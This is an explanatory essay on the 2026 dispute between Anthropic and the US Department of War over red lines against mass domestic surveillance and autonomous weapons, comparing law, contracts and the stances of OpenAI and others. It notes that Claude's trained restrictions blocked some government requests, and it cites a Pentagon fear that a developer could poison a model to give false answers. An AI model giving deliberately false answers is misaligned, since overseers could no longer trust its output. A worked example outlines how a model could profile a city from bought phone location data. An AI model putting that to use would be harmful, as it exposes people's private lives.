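# How AI companies keep or abandon ethical limits when dealing with governments

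## What governments ask for and what AI companies promise

Governments buy artificial intelligence (AI) from private companies for much of the same work as any large organisation, such as summarising documents, writing software and answering staff questions. Armed forces and intelligence services also use it where a mistake can kill someone or expose a citizen's private life. US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's language model, since 2024, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive lists intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among the uses. The company that trained a model usually knows more than the customer about where it fails, while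 the customer holds the legal authority and is responsible for what happens. Each side therefore has some claim to decide what the model may do, and when they disagree, the company must either loosen its limit or risk losing the sale.

In the best-documented disagreement, the customer is the US Department of Defense ("the Pentagon"), which has used the name Department of War since September 2025. On 14 July 2025, its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The office wanted help with "agentic" work, in which a model carries out a task over many steps.

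Anthropic supplies the Pentagon with Claude Gov, the versions of Claude for US national security users, and Amodei says it was the first leading AI developer on the government's classified networks. OpenAI makes ChatGPT. Google makes the Gemini models and also rents computing power to public agencies. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes Grok. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, by Annett and Giordano, describes the Pentagon's plan to run Grok on both classified and unclassified networks. Microsoft was not part of the July 2025 awards, but it supplies the US government with cloud computing and office software. It also sells access to OpenAI's models through its own cloud, so Microsoft's terms can apply when an official uses a model that another company made.

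### Lawful requests and red lines

In his AI strategy memo of 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Department of War officials 180 days to add "any lawful use" language to every contract for AI services. Such a clause, also worded as "all lawful uses" or "all lawful purposes", lets the government use an AI system for any lawful purpose. Hegseth justified the wider strategy by the need for speed, writing that the danger of moving too slowly outweighs "the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is how closely a model's behavior matches what people intend.

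The demand came before the memo. The US District Court for the Northern District of California dates it to autumn 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic were discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's platform for giving its three million personnel access to AI models. Tillipman (2026) notes in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that the General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, has also proposed a similar term.

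A company that agrees with the Pentagon's request takes the compliance-first stance, which is that a company should permit any lawful use by its government customer and rely on law and contract to prevent abuse. One argument for this stance is democratic. Hegseth objected to "unelected tech executives" deciding the fate of the armed forces, and voters can indeed remove a president but not a chief executive. The other argument is practical. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell, quoted in Common Dreams, argued that Anthropic's terms could jeopardise military operations and put troops at risk.

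A red line is a use that a company says it will refuse even when it is lawful and the customer asks for it. A company that refuses only illegal requests promises no more than a compliance-first company would.

Amodei's statement describes how US agencies can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. A single record usually reveals little, but a capable model can combine millions of them into an account of any person's life. Suppose an agency wants Claude to do that for a whole city, and its lawyers correctly conclude that no law forbids it. A company that treats the law as its only limit would supply the model, but Anthropic would refuse because one of its two red lines covers mass domestic surveillance.

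Its other red line covers fully autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets with no human involved. Amodei accepts that such weapons may one day prove critical to national defence, but he refuses to allow this use because today's models are too unreliable to run them and the oversight they need does not yet exist. Better engineering and oversight could therefore end this refusal. No improvement in the model would end the refusal on surveillance, which a change in the law is more likely to make unnecessary.

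Both refusals are narrow. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for Pentagon work allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. Rosen points out in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* that neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's agreement bars mass surveillance of foreign nationals.

Hegseth nevertheless accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations. Anthropic maintains that its restrictions concern broad areas of use and leave operational decisions to the military. Whether such restrictions amount to a veto depends largely on how the company handles exceptions. A ban on a whole category of use is decided in advance. But Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, declared that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception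 to a red line. If a commander had to seek permission that way, it would look something like a veto. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the usage restrictions themselves.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) announced a contract for "all lawful purposes" along with three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. How much those red lines add to existing law depends on the contract's wording, which repeatedly refers to that law and to Pentagon policy.

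### What can restrain a government customer

Four things can hold a government customer back: law, contract, technology and the company's willingness to walk away.

Law binds the government whatever the company does. For instance, the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution limits searches, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act regulates spying for foreign intelligence. But the Pentagon writes some of the relevant rules itself. Directive 3000.09, which requires rigorous testing of autonomous weapons before deployment, is internal policy, and Rosen points out that no statute backs it. The Pentagon can therefore rewrite the directive without Congress, even if a company is relying on it. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, President Trump ordered the Secretary of War to update the directive within 90 days.

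A contract can forbid what the law allows, but it binds only the parties that sign it and is slow to enforce. Tillipman, who works on procurement law at George Washington University, observes that the government acts first on its own interpretation of the terms, while a dispute may take months or years to resolve. The company may also never learn of a breach.

Technical safeguards can stop a use at the moment someone attempts it. They include model training, classifiers (programs that flag or block suspect requests), hosting arrangements and monitoring. Their strength depends heavily on who runs the system. Once Claude Gov is in place on Pentagon systems, Anthropic cannot see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down, so the US District Court for the Northern District of California described the restrictions on Pentagon use as purely contractual. OpenAI instead hosts its models in the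 cloud, runs its own classifiers and involves security-cleared staff.

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit focused more on the restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude. The majority stressed that these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The two descriptions are compatible, since training shapes a model's refusals wherever it runs, even if the company can't control it remotely. The California record qualifies the point, because the refusals it describes, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, came from the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which the agency was using in place of Claude Gov.

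The remaining option is to decline or end a contract and bear the loss. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it would not accept the two red lines. A threat to leave is only as strong as the customer's need, and Hegseth told Anthropic in February 2026 that he had many other vendors who had never raised its concerns. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that by September, the Pentagon's chief technology officer was saying that about 90% of the classified AI workload had moved off Anthropic. Anthropic kept its own terms by refusing, but it could not control what the replacement models would do.

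A government can also make leaving expensive, or try to prevent it. Hegseth threatened Anthropic with both the Defense Production Act and a supply chain risk designation. The Act, passed in 1950, lets the US president direct private companies to serve national defence needs. The designation lets the government exclude a supplier from sensitive systems on security grounds. It is more typically used against companies suspected of ties to adversarial governments, according to Croxton (2026) in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*.

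In the June memorandum, the White House told national security agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that US forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. A company can still decline its next contract, but the policy seeks to prevent it from withdrawing a model already in service without approval.

### Usage policies and the kinds of contract

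Most AI companies publish a usage policy, a list of permitted and forbidden uses. It binds a government customer only if the contract includes it. A company may also write a separate policy for a particular customer, as Anthropic did for the Pentagon, so the published policy may not match what a soldier or analyst is allowed to do.

A standard US procurement contract follows the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a rulebook with ready-made clauses and a procedure for disputes. The government can end such a contract for its own convenience or order changes to the work. During a dispute, the contractor typically has to keep working and seek compensation later, usually in money.

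An other transaction agreement is a US government contract that is exempt from most standard procurement rules, so the parties negotiate most of its terms. A company with a red line can ask for terms that the standard rules lack. But the usual disputes statute does not apply, so the company has few exit rights or remedies beyond those it negotiated. Tillipman identifies Anthropic's July 2025 award, for a two-year prototype, as an agreement of this type. OpenAI has not disclosed which type of agreement it signed in 2026, so outsiders cannot easily assess its rights in a dispute.

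Many models reach the government through another contractor. Claude, for example, runs on classified networks inside the Maven Smart System, made by the data company Palantir. The limits on a model's use may then be in a commercial agreement between the developer and the contractor, with different remedies from those in any contract the developer has with the government. Judging a company's promise therefore requires knowing which agreement contains it and who signed that agreement.

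### The 2026 dispute in outline

Most of the evidence on these questions is American, because US contracts and court records are the most open. Anthropic's lawsuits put months of emails between Amodei and Michael on the court record, and OpenAI published extracts from its contract. There is less European law to examine. Constantin notes that the European Union's AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so a European company that refused a military use could rely only on its contract.

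The main events, with court dates from the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, are these:

- 14 July 2025: The Pentagon announces contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.
- Autumn 2025: The Pentagon asks Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses".
- 26 February 2026: Anthropic publicly refuses to drop its two red lines.
- 27 February: Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announces the supply chain risk designation. OpenAI reaches its own agreement with the Pentagon.
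- 4 March: Anthropic receives formal notice of the designation, which Hegseth made under two different laws.
- 9 March: Anthropic sues in California and Washington.
- 27 August: The California court strikes down one designation as unlawful retaliation.
- 25 September: The Washington appeals court upholds the other by two votes to one, as reported in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).
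- 13 October: Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely.

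## Deciding whether to set limits beyond the law

Before a company negotiates a contract or builds a safeguard, it has to decide whether to refuse any uses that the law allows. The decision depends partly on the use and partly on who should have the final say. Someone can think mass surveillance is wrong and still believe that voters, through their elected officials, should be the ones to forbid it.

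### The case for deferring to government

The main argument for deference is democratic, and it has supporters outside the Pentagon. The technology analyst Ben Thompson argues in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment* that the Department of War answers to an elected president, whereas Amodei is "not elected and not accountable to the public". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a public question-and-answer session quoted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman Answers Questions on X.com About Pentagon Deal, Threats to Anthropic* that unelected company leaders should not have as much power as an elected government. He said OpenAI would switch off its models if the Pentagon broke the rules, but not because it disagreed with a lawful military decision: "We trust their authority."

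Palmer Luckey, who founded the defence company Anduril, thinks even a couple of modest-looking red lines can threaten that authority. As Wiblin (2026) recounts in *Are Anthropic and its supporters hypocritical, naive, and anti-democratic?*, Luckey points out that even a ban on targeting innocent civilians requires somebody to decide who counts as a civilian and what counts as targeting. If the company interprets the ban, an executive is settling a question of military policy. Limits on surveillance are also difficult to interpret. Emelia Probasco, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, says in Scientific American's *How Anthropic’s safety-first ethos collided with the Pentagon* that "whole armies of lawyers" are trying to interpret the phrase "illegal surveillance of Americans".

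The argument also gets stronger as AI gets more powerful. Anthropic and its rivals have compared AI to nuclear weapons for years, and the Takshashila Institution's *The Non-Proliferation Trap* argues in response that an elected government has a better claim than a company to control anything that dangerous.

But elected legislators had not decided the matter. The technology blog Birchtree objects that the Pentagon relied on executive power alone, because Congress had passed no law on military uses of AI. Even Gruber (2026), a blogger who reads Thompson's essay as a case against rule by corporations, remarks that Congress was absent throughout. Elected officials also disagreed with one another. On 27 February, Senator Markey's office (2026) published a letter to Hegseth calling the Pentagon's threats "a chilling abuse of government power". In a YouGov/Economist poll that Wiblin cites, nearly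 twice as many Americans supported AI companies restricting military use as said the military should use the tools however it wants.

Polls and senators' letters that support a company's limit weaken the claim that the limit goes against public opinion, although a poll gives the company no authority and a senator's letter doesn't represent the position of Congress. The argument that companies should defer to democratic decisions is much more persuasive when legislators have debated a use and allowed it than when the use is lawful only because nobody has legislated.

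The Pentagon also argues that depending on a company's model creates risks. After US forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, Anthropic asked Palantir whether the operation had used Claude. Anthropic describes the question as routine, but Pentagon official Emil Michael took it as a warning. Claude was then the only model approved for classified work, and *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026) quotes Michael's fear that a refusal or an outage during "the next fight like this one" would put troops at risk. Michael also worried that a rogue developer could "poison the model", such as by training it to give deliberately false answers.

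The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank founded by former Trump officials, turned this worry into a legal argument. Thayer (2026) writes in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company cannot expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". AFPI argues that a supplier's ability to withhold or alter the technology creates a risk even if the supplier intends no sabotage.

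The size of that risk depends on what the supplier can do. Anthropic has no remote control over Claude Gov, so the fear of a sudden shutdown looks exaggerated, but a refusal it trained into the model could still interrupt an operation. Michael's remedy was to bring in several suppliers, all on "the same exact terms". Having several suppliers protects the Pentagon from an outage whatever their terms, but it doesn't help with a use that all of them refuse. That is one reason for the Pentagon to want an any-lawful-use clause in every contract.

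The remaining argument is that officials know facts about military operations that a company doesn't. Michael told Pirate Wires (2026) that he had inherited 25 pages of terms and conditions, which barred the Pentagon from using Claude even to plan a strike. He then spent three months putting scenarios to Anthropic. In one, hundreds of drones descend on a sleeping base and only an AI-guided laser can stop them. Anthropic agreed to an exception. In another, hypersonic missiles leave 90 seconds to respond, too little time for a human. Michael said Anthropic's response to this scenario was to tell him to call each time he needed an exception, which Anthropic has called "patently false". Michael concluded that he could not foresee every exception a department of three million people would need.

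His scenarios are good evidence that a broad ban will cover cases it was never meant to cover. But both involve a machine shooting at other machines, so a narrower ban could exempt them. They also have no bearing on surveillance of Americans, which Michael himself said was "not our business".

### Refusing a sale and controlling a customer

People on both sides often confuse a company's power to refuse a sale with its power to control a customer. A company refuses a sale when it declines a contract or announces in advance that it will not supply its systems for a certain use. It controls a customer when it decides what the customer may do with a system already in service, for example by approving exceptions one at a time or suspending access.

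The right to refuse is fairly uncontroversial. Thayer accepts that a company may "criticize the government and decline its business". Amodei said in an interview on the day of Hegseth's announcement that he would have respected a Pentagon decision to use another contractor (CBS News, *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*). Wiblin, who defends Anthropic, agrees that the Pentagon may have had a reasonable argument for ending the contract. He adds that democracy lets the public choose its leaders but does not oblige anyone to supply those leaders on whatever terms they set.

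Luckey goes further than AFPI. *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong* (Angelo, 2026) quotes him as saying that a defence company which sets itself stricter limits than the law does, even just on "who they'll work with", is rejecting democracy for a "corporatocracy". One of his examples is Google, which left Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to analyse drone footage, in 2018 after thousands of its employees protested. Luckey fears that such refusals would give executives more power over foreign policy than the president has.

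Google's refusal limited what Google itself would build, but it did not stop the programme. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) reports that Palantir quickly took over Google's contract, and that the programme produced the Maven Smart System, which US forces have used for strikes in Iraq, Syria and Iran.

A contractual restriction is somewhere between refusal and control. The customer agrees to it before buying, but it applies afterwards. It becomes more like control if the company alone interprets the wording and can act on that interpretation immediately, especially when the customer has no other supplier. For a time the Pentagon had no other supplier on its classified networks, so AFPI's objection had some merit.

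AFPI's account of how the dispute arose is less convincing. *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case* (O'Neill, 2026) describes Anthropic as selling into the defence system and then claiming the right to decide how the country may use its technology. But according to Amodei, Anthropic's contracts with the Pentagon had never included the two disputed uses. If so, the Pentagon bought Claude with those limits and later asked Anthropic to remove them.

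### The case for red lines

A company with the right to refuse a government's request must still decide what it ought to refuse. Amodei's main reason for going beyond the law is that technology has overtaken it. Analysing purchased data on a mass scale "actually isn't illegal", he told CBS News. "It was just never useful before the era of AI." No agency had enough analysts to study the records of millions of people, so those people had a practical protection that the law did not give them. A capable model can do the analysts' work, which removes that protection before legislators have voted on whether to allow it.

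Michael replied in his Pirate Wires interview that AI companies also buy databases and scrape the internet on a massive scale. That's a fair complaint about privacy law in general. But a company can't arrest or prosecute people with what it learns, so the same data is more dangerous when a government has it.

The CBS interviewer, Jo Ling Kent, raised the problem that if AI keeps advancing this fast, Congress may never catch up, and a temporary limit would become permanent. Amodei replied that the law needs to catch up only once, on a small number of issues. He also conceded that having a company argue with the Pentagon is not the right long-term solution and that Congress should act. His argument that the law is outdated therefore supports a limit only until Congress acts. If Congress debated the mass analysis of purchased data and expressly allowed it, Anthropic could no longer blame legislative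 delay. It would have to rely on Amodei's other claim, that such surveillance abuses the government's authority "even where it's technically legal".

Another reason is that the maker knows how its product fails. Kent pointed out that Boeing builds military aircraft without telling the armed forces what to do with them. Amodei answered that generals understand aircraft, which have been around for a long time, but that AI is changing too fast for them to understand it as well. He said Anthropic is "a good judge of what our models can do reliably".

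This works much better for weapons than for surveillance. A model that misidentifies a target may kill a civilian or a friendly soldier, and its developer may be the first to know how often that is likely. With mass surveillance, the main danger is that the model will work well. Even for weapons, knowing the error rate doesn't settle whether the risk is worth taking. An officer whose base is under attack by drones may reasonably prefer an unreliable defence to none. The developer's knowledge gives it a strong reason to warn the customer, and to withhold a product it considers unfit, but the officer also knows things that matter to the decision.

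The last reason is complicity. A supplier that knowingly helps an agency track peaceful critics shares moral responsibility for what happens to them, even if a statute permits the tracking and may protect the supplier in court.

### What international standards expect of companies

The idea that companies have duties beyond the law long predates the dispute over Claude. Its best-known statement is the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in June 2011. The principles set a standard for every company, whatever its size or industry, so they apply equally to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft. They create no new obligations in international law.

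Principle 11 is that companies should respect human rights. According to its commentary, this responsibility applies "over and above compliance with national laws", regardless of whether governments meet their own obligations. These rights include at least those in the International Bill of Human Rights, such as the rights to life and privacy. In armed conflict, companies should also respect international humanitarian law. A company that treats national law as its only limit falls short of this standard.

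The responsibility also extends to what customers do. Under Principle 13, companies should avoid contributing to harm, and should try to prevent harm that is directly linked to their products through a business relationship. The commentary includes relationships with government bodies. Under Principle 19, a company that contributes to an abuse should stop doing so and use its leverage to reduce any remaining harm. If its product is only linked to the abuse, the company should weigh its leverage, the severity of the abuse and the harm that leaving might cause. If it has no leverage and cannot get any, it should consider ending the relationship.

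Under Principle 23, companies should obey all applicable laws and respect human rights, and when the two conflict, they should look for ways to honour the principles behind those rights. According to the UN Guiding Principles Reporting Framework's *The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, a company should follow human rights standards where national law demands less, and honour them as far as the law allows where the two conflict.

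US law was weak on the issue behind Anthropic's refusal in February 2026. It may have allowed the Pentagon to analyse purchased data, but no law required Anthropic to help, so the company could follow the higher standard without breaking any rule. A government order under the Defense Production Act could have created a conflict between the law and that standard. The Guiding Principles contain no instruction for companies to defy such an order.

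Principle 23 is stricter about gross human rights abuses, and holds that companies should treat the risk of contributing to them as a matter of legal compliance wherever they operate. A practical reason, given in the commentary to Principle 17, is that a company or its staff may be aiding a crime under international criminal law if they knowingly give practical help that has a substantial effect on it. The commentary also recognises a looser, non-legal complicity, as when people see a company as benefiting from someone else's abuse.

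None of this shows that Anthropic's particular red lines are the right ones. The Guiding Principles call for companies to keep assessing who might be harmed, and they protect people of every nationality. By this standard, Anthropic and OpenAI would also need to examine their foreign intelligence work, which their surveillance limits don't cover.

Business ethics draws a related distinction between compliance and integrity. A compliance programme is meant to stop staff from breaking the law, usually through rules, training and penalties. Paine (1994), in *Managing for Organizational Integrity*, favoured combining concern for the law with managers' responsibility for ethical behaviour, and building a company's values into its daily operations. A later law review article, *Modeling the Message*, warns that programmes based on command and control can undermine their own goals.

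The compliance-first stance is more than a compliance programme, because Altman defends deference by appealing to democracy, which is an ethical value, and a company could reach his position after serious reflection. Paine's contrast is more useful for judging how a company reaches its position and whether that position affects its work. OpenAI did poorly on reflection. Altman admitted that the Pentagon deal "was definitely rushed" (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*). Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior robotics engineer, resigned from OpenAI, and Ma quotes her complaint that surveillance and lethal autonomy "deserved more deliberation than they got". OpenAI did say it would not ask employees to support Pentagon projects against their wishes, but Anthropic kept its limits when they threatened its contract, which is better evidence that its values affected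 a decision.

### Deference to an authoritarian government

Suppose an authoritarian government makes it a crime to criticise the president, then asks an AI company for a model that can identify critics from their private messages. This use is lawful in that country, so a company that permits every lawful use and treats all governments alike would have to supply the model.

Supporters of deference can reply that companies owe it only to accountable governments. Altman speaks of a "democratically elected government", and AFPI refers to officials accountable to the American people. On this view, a law deserves respect because citizens can vote out the people who made it, which they can't do under a dictator. I think most people would find this a good reply, but it means that legality alone doesn't justify deference, and companies have to judge which governments are accountable.

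Luckey would leave that judgement to Washington. Angelo quotes him as saying the US government should tell him whom he "can and cannot sell to". His rule would stop an American company from arming an enemy, but it would give the company no reason to refuse a sale to a repressive ally if Washington approved it.

A democracy is more accountable for some of its actions than for others. Voters can't judge a classified programme they have never heard of. Some uses of AI could also weaken accountability. A government that can map the contacts of every journalist and opponent is harder to expose and vote out. Amodei raised a similar concern about weapons with CBS News, imagining ten million drones commanded by one person or a small group, with no human soldiers who might refuse an order. Anyone who defers to a government because voters can remove it has good reason not to help make it harder to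 remove.

Wiblin suggests that a far-sighted defence secretary might welcome such limits as protection against a less scrupulous successor.

Altman seems to accept part of this. He said on X that he was "terrified" of AI companies acting as if they had more power than the government, but Kahn reports that he would be equally terrified if the government decided that mass domestic surveillance was acceptable. Although he mostly puts compliance first, he also pledged that OpenAI would not conduct such surveillance even if it became legal, because "it violates the Constitution", according to Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026).

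Altman's reasoning shows that a company cannot avoid interpreting the law. If the courts upheld a surveillance programme that he considered unconstitutional, he would have to accept their view or act on his own view. When asked whether a later dispute over legality could make OpenAI a supply chain risk too, he said he was worried about it, but that OpenAI would take on that fight if it had to.

Anthropic also treats some governments differently from others. Amodei says that it gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. That decision suited US policy towards China, so it was weak evidence that Anthropic would refuse the US government.

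### Red lines from a company with bad values

The right to refuse protects bad companies as well as good ones. If the leaders of a major AI company sympathised with a hostile foreign power, they might rule out any use of their model that would help to defend that power's neighbours. They could claim the same freedom as Anthropic and call their refusal a matter of conscience, and people might die because the defenders lacked the model. Deferring to the law would prevent this kind of harm, but it would not stop a company with bad values from selling every harmful use that the law allows.

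A company's bad refusal does little damage when the government has several good suppliers, but when it has only one, that company's prejudices can become national policy. The potential damage may grow as governments rely more on AI. Dwarkesh Patel of the Dwarkesh Podcast predicts in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* that within 20 years AIs will make up 99% of the workforce in the military, the government and the private sector. If he is even roughly right, the values of a few developers could affect almost everything a government does.

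This creates a trade-off for anyone who supports red lines. A company's refusal will prevent little if the government can easily replace it. A harder-to-replace company may prevent more, but its refusal can threaten democratic control, which is the kind of power AFPI objects to. Toh and Mullins argue that the government should rebuild its own capacity to develop and oversee key parts of its AI infrastructure, especially its data systems. The military mostly rents this technology, so an any-lawful-use clause gives it permission to use a model but little ability to inspect or change one.

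Openness also matters, because the government can reject a narrow restriction and outsiders can criticise it if the company announces it before the sale. The government has no such choice if a company secretly trains a model to fail, as Michael feared a rogue developer might. Human rights standards also help, because outsiders can check a red line against them without having to trust the executives' personal values.

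Outsiders can also ask whether a company applies its limits to governments of every party. According to SecurityWeek, some of the Anthropic contracts that Michael found too restrictive dated from Joe Biden's presidency, so the company had restricted military use under a Democratic president before it refused a Republican one. This is evidence that its limits were not partisan, although President Trump implied they were by calling Anthropic "left wing" and "woke".

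## Choosing the limits: what US law on surveillance and weapons leaves open

An outsider can test whether a company's ethical limit is stricter than the law by looking for a use that the limit forbids and the law allows. Anthropic's limit on mass domestic surveillance is stricter because US agencies can buy data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. Its limit on fully autonomous weapons is a clearer case, because no US statute bans such weapons.

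### Surveillance law and the trade in personal data

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, so police usually need a warrant from a judge to search a home or read private messages. In the 1970s, the Supreme Court held that people lose most of this protection for records they share with a business, such as a bank or a phone company. The Court made an exception in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), after investigators obtained four months of a robbery suspect's location records from his phone company. It held, five to four, that the government generally needs a warrant for such records because they reveal so much about a person's life. The majority called its decision narrow. The case dealt with records the government had compelled a company to hand over, and the Court did not address records that a company offers for sale.

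Many phone apps collect their users' locations, which data brokers combine and resell. A 1986 law, the Stored Communications Act, stops phone companies from simply giving customers' records to the government, but it generally doesn't apply to brokers. In January 2021, the Defense Intelligence Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, told Senator Ron Wyden's office that it bought phone location data, some of it from phones in the United States. The agency did not believe that *Carpenter* required a warrant for this, and said its staff had searched the US data five times in two and a half years.

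Lawyers disagree about whether the agency was right. Its defenders argue that a purchase involves no compulsion, and that the government may buy what any advertiser can. Critics reply that a month of someone's movements reveals as much when an agency buys the data as when it compels a company to hand it over, and that few people who install a weather app realise they are agreeing to such sales. The Court's reasoning in *Carpenter* favours the critics, although the case did not involve a purchase.

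The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978 covers wiretaps and other electronic surveillance for foreign intelligence. To target someone inside the United States, the government normally needs an order from a special court, which must find probable cause to believe that the person is working for a foreign power. In 2008, Congress added Section 702, which lets agencies obtain foreigners' messages from US companies without a separate order for each target, provided the foreigners are abroad. In doing so, agencies can also collect messages that Americans send to those foreigners. But FISA mainly regulates how agencies intercept communications, and buying app data generally falls outside its definition of electronic surveillance.

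Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981, governs much of the intelligence work that FISA doesn't cover. It allows intelligence agencies to collect information about Americans only for certain purposes and under procedures that the attorney general approves, and says they should use the least intrusive methods feasible. But the Pentagon's procedures count information that anyone can buy as "publicly available", which makes it much easier to collect. A president can also amend the order without Congress's approval.

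### An example: one million phones

An example with invented numbers illustrates the gap. A Pentagon intelligence agency pays a broker for 30 days of location records from one million phones in an American city. The file lists each phone's position 100 times a day, for a total of three billion positions. The broker has replaced each owner's name with an advertising number. The agency wants to use a model to identify the owners and the people they know.

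The model begins with the place where each phone is kept overnight, usually the owner's home, and checks the address against property records and social media. Removing the names gives the owners little protection. In a 2013 study of 1.5 million people's phone records, de Montjoye and colleagues found that four approximate places and times could single out 95% of them. Next, the model looks for phones that are repeatedly within a few metres of each other for an hour. One million phones make about 500 billion possible pairs, but ordinary software can quickly discard those that never come close. Finally, the model writes a page about each owner, listing friends, doctors, places of worship and any protests attended.

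| Step | What US law does | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Take the records from a phone company without a warrant | Forbids it, apart from emergencies and similar exceptions | *Carpenter* |
| Buy similar records from a broker | Leaves it disputed, though agencies have treated it as lawful | *Carpenter* did not address purchases, and FISA generally doesn't apply |
| Match phones to names using public records | Mostly permits it | No general rule requires a new warrant to analyse data an agency lawfully holds |
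| Map who meets whom across the city | Leaves it disputed | Some judges and scholars think combining many records can itself amount to a search |
| Keep a file on people because they attended a protest | Forbids it unless an exception applies | The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts records of how Americans exercise First Amendment rights |
| Read the owners' private messages | Forbids it without a court order in most cases | The Fourth Amendment and FISA |

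The Privacy Act offers some protection here, although it did not come up in the dispute. But it has exceptions for records that a statute authorises and for authorised law enforcement, and courts have sometimes read the law enforcement exception broadly. A person on the list would also have trouble suing. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to the Army's monitoring of civilian political activity because the plaintiffs could not show that it had done them specific harm.

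AI changes the cost of this kind of profiling much more than its legality. Suppose a human analyst needs half an hour to write each profile. One million profiles would take 500,000 hours, or a year's work for 250 analysts, and would cost $25 million at $100,000 per analyst. If a model can write a profile for five cents, the same million would cost $50,000. With 1,000 copies of the model working at once, each taking a minute per profile, the agency could profile the whole city in about 17 hours.

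Some of this was possible before language models. In 2019, New York Times journalists obtained a file covering more than 12 million phones and identified individual owners. A language model can also read related text, such as posts, newsletters and court filings, and use it to draw conclusions about everybody in the file instead of a few interesting people. But if the model names the right owner 95% of the time, 50,000 of every million profiles will be about the wrong person.

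### Anthropic's reasons and the Pentagon's reply on surveillance

Amodei made the point about changing capabilities in his emails to Emil Michael. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic believed that AI enables kinds of surveillance that "existing law was not written to address". The emails and declarations also contain the more technical worry that Claude might collect "more information about U.S. persons than the user intended". For instance, an analyst might ask about one suspect's contacts, and an agent with access to the whole file might also profile the contacts' families.

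That worry would fade if models became better at staying within instructions. In public, Anthropic objected to mass domestic surveillance only on the basis of rights. Its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) describes such surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights, and gives unreliability as the reason only for the limit on weapons.

In a statement quoted in Newswav's *One of the lawmakers in illegal orders video introduces bill to limit*, Sean Parnell replied for the Pentagon that it had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal". OpenAI had the same understanding of the Pentagon's view after its own negotiations.

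Parnell's claim depends on what "mass surveillance" means, and no US statute defines the term. He is right if it means intercepting the messages of millions of Americans without court orders. His claim is harder to defend if the term includes buying their location records and matching them to names, because the Defense Intelligence Agency, part of his own department, took the position in 2021 that it could lawfully buy the records. OpenAI evidently saw the ambiguity too, since it added a sentence about commercially acquired data to its agreement within days of announcing the agreement.

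The Pentagon can fairly argue that five searches in two and a half years is hardly mass surveillance. But the agency chose this restraint, and did so when examining the data took more labour. If the department has no interest in profiling Americans from bought data, a clear ban on doing so should barely affect its work. Anthropic similarly said that, to the best of its knowledge, its two exceptions had not affected a single government mission. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Anthropic can't see what the Pentagon asks Claude to do.

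### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its internal policy on autonomous weapons, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. One of its purposes, according to the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is to reduce the probability and consequences of failures. The 2012 text, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human ..." The 2023 version keeps essentially the same definition. With semi-autonomous weapons, which include many guided missiles, a person chooses the target and the weapon steers itself to it.

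The directive does not ban either type. Its central requirement is that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. That phrase has never had a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks on these weapons, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term and said that human judgment does not require manual control of the weapon. People can instead exercise it in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon.

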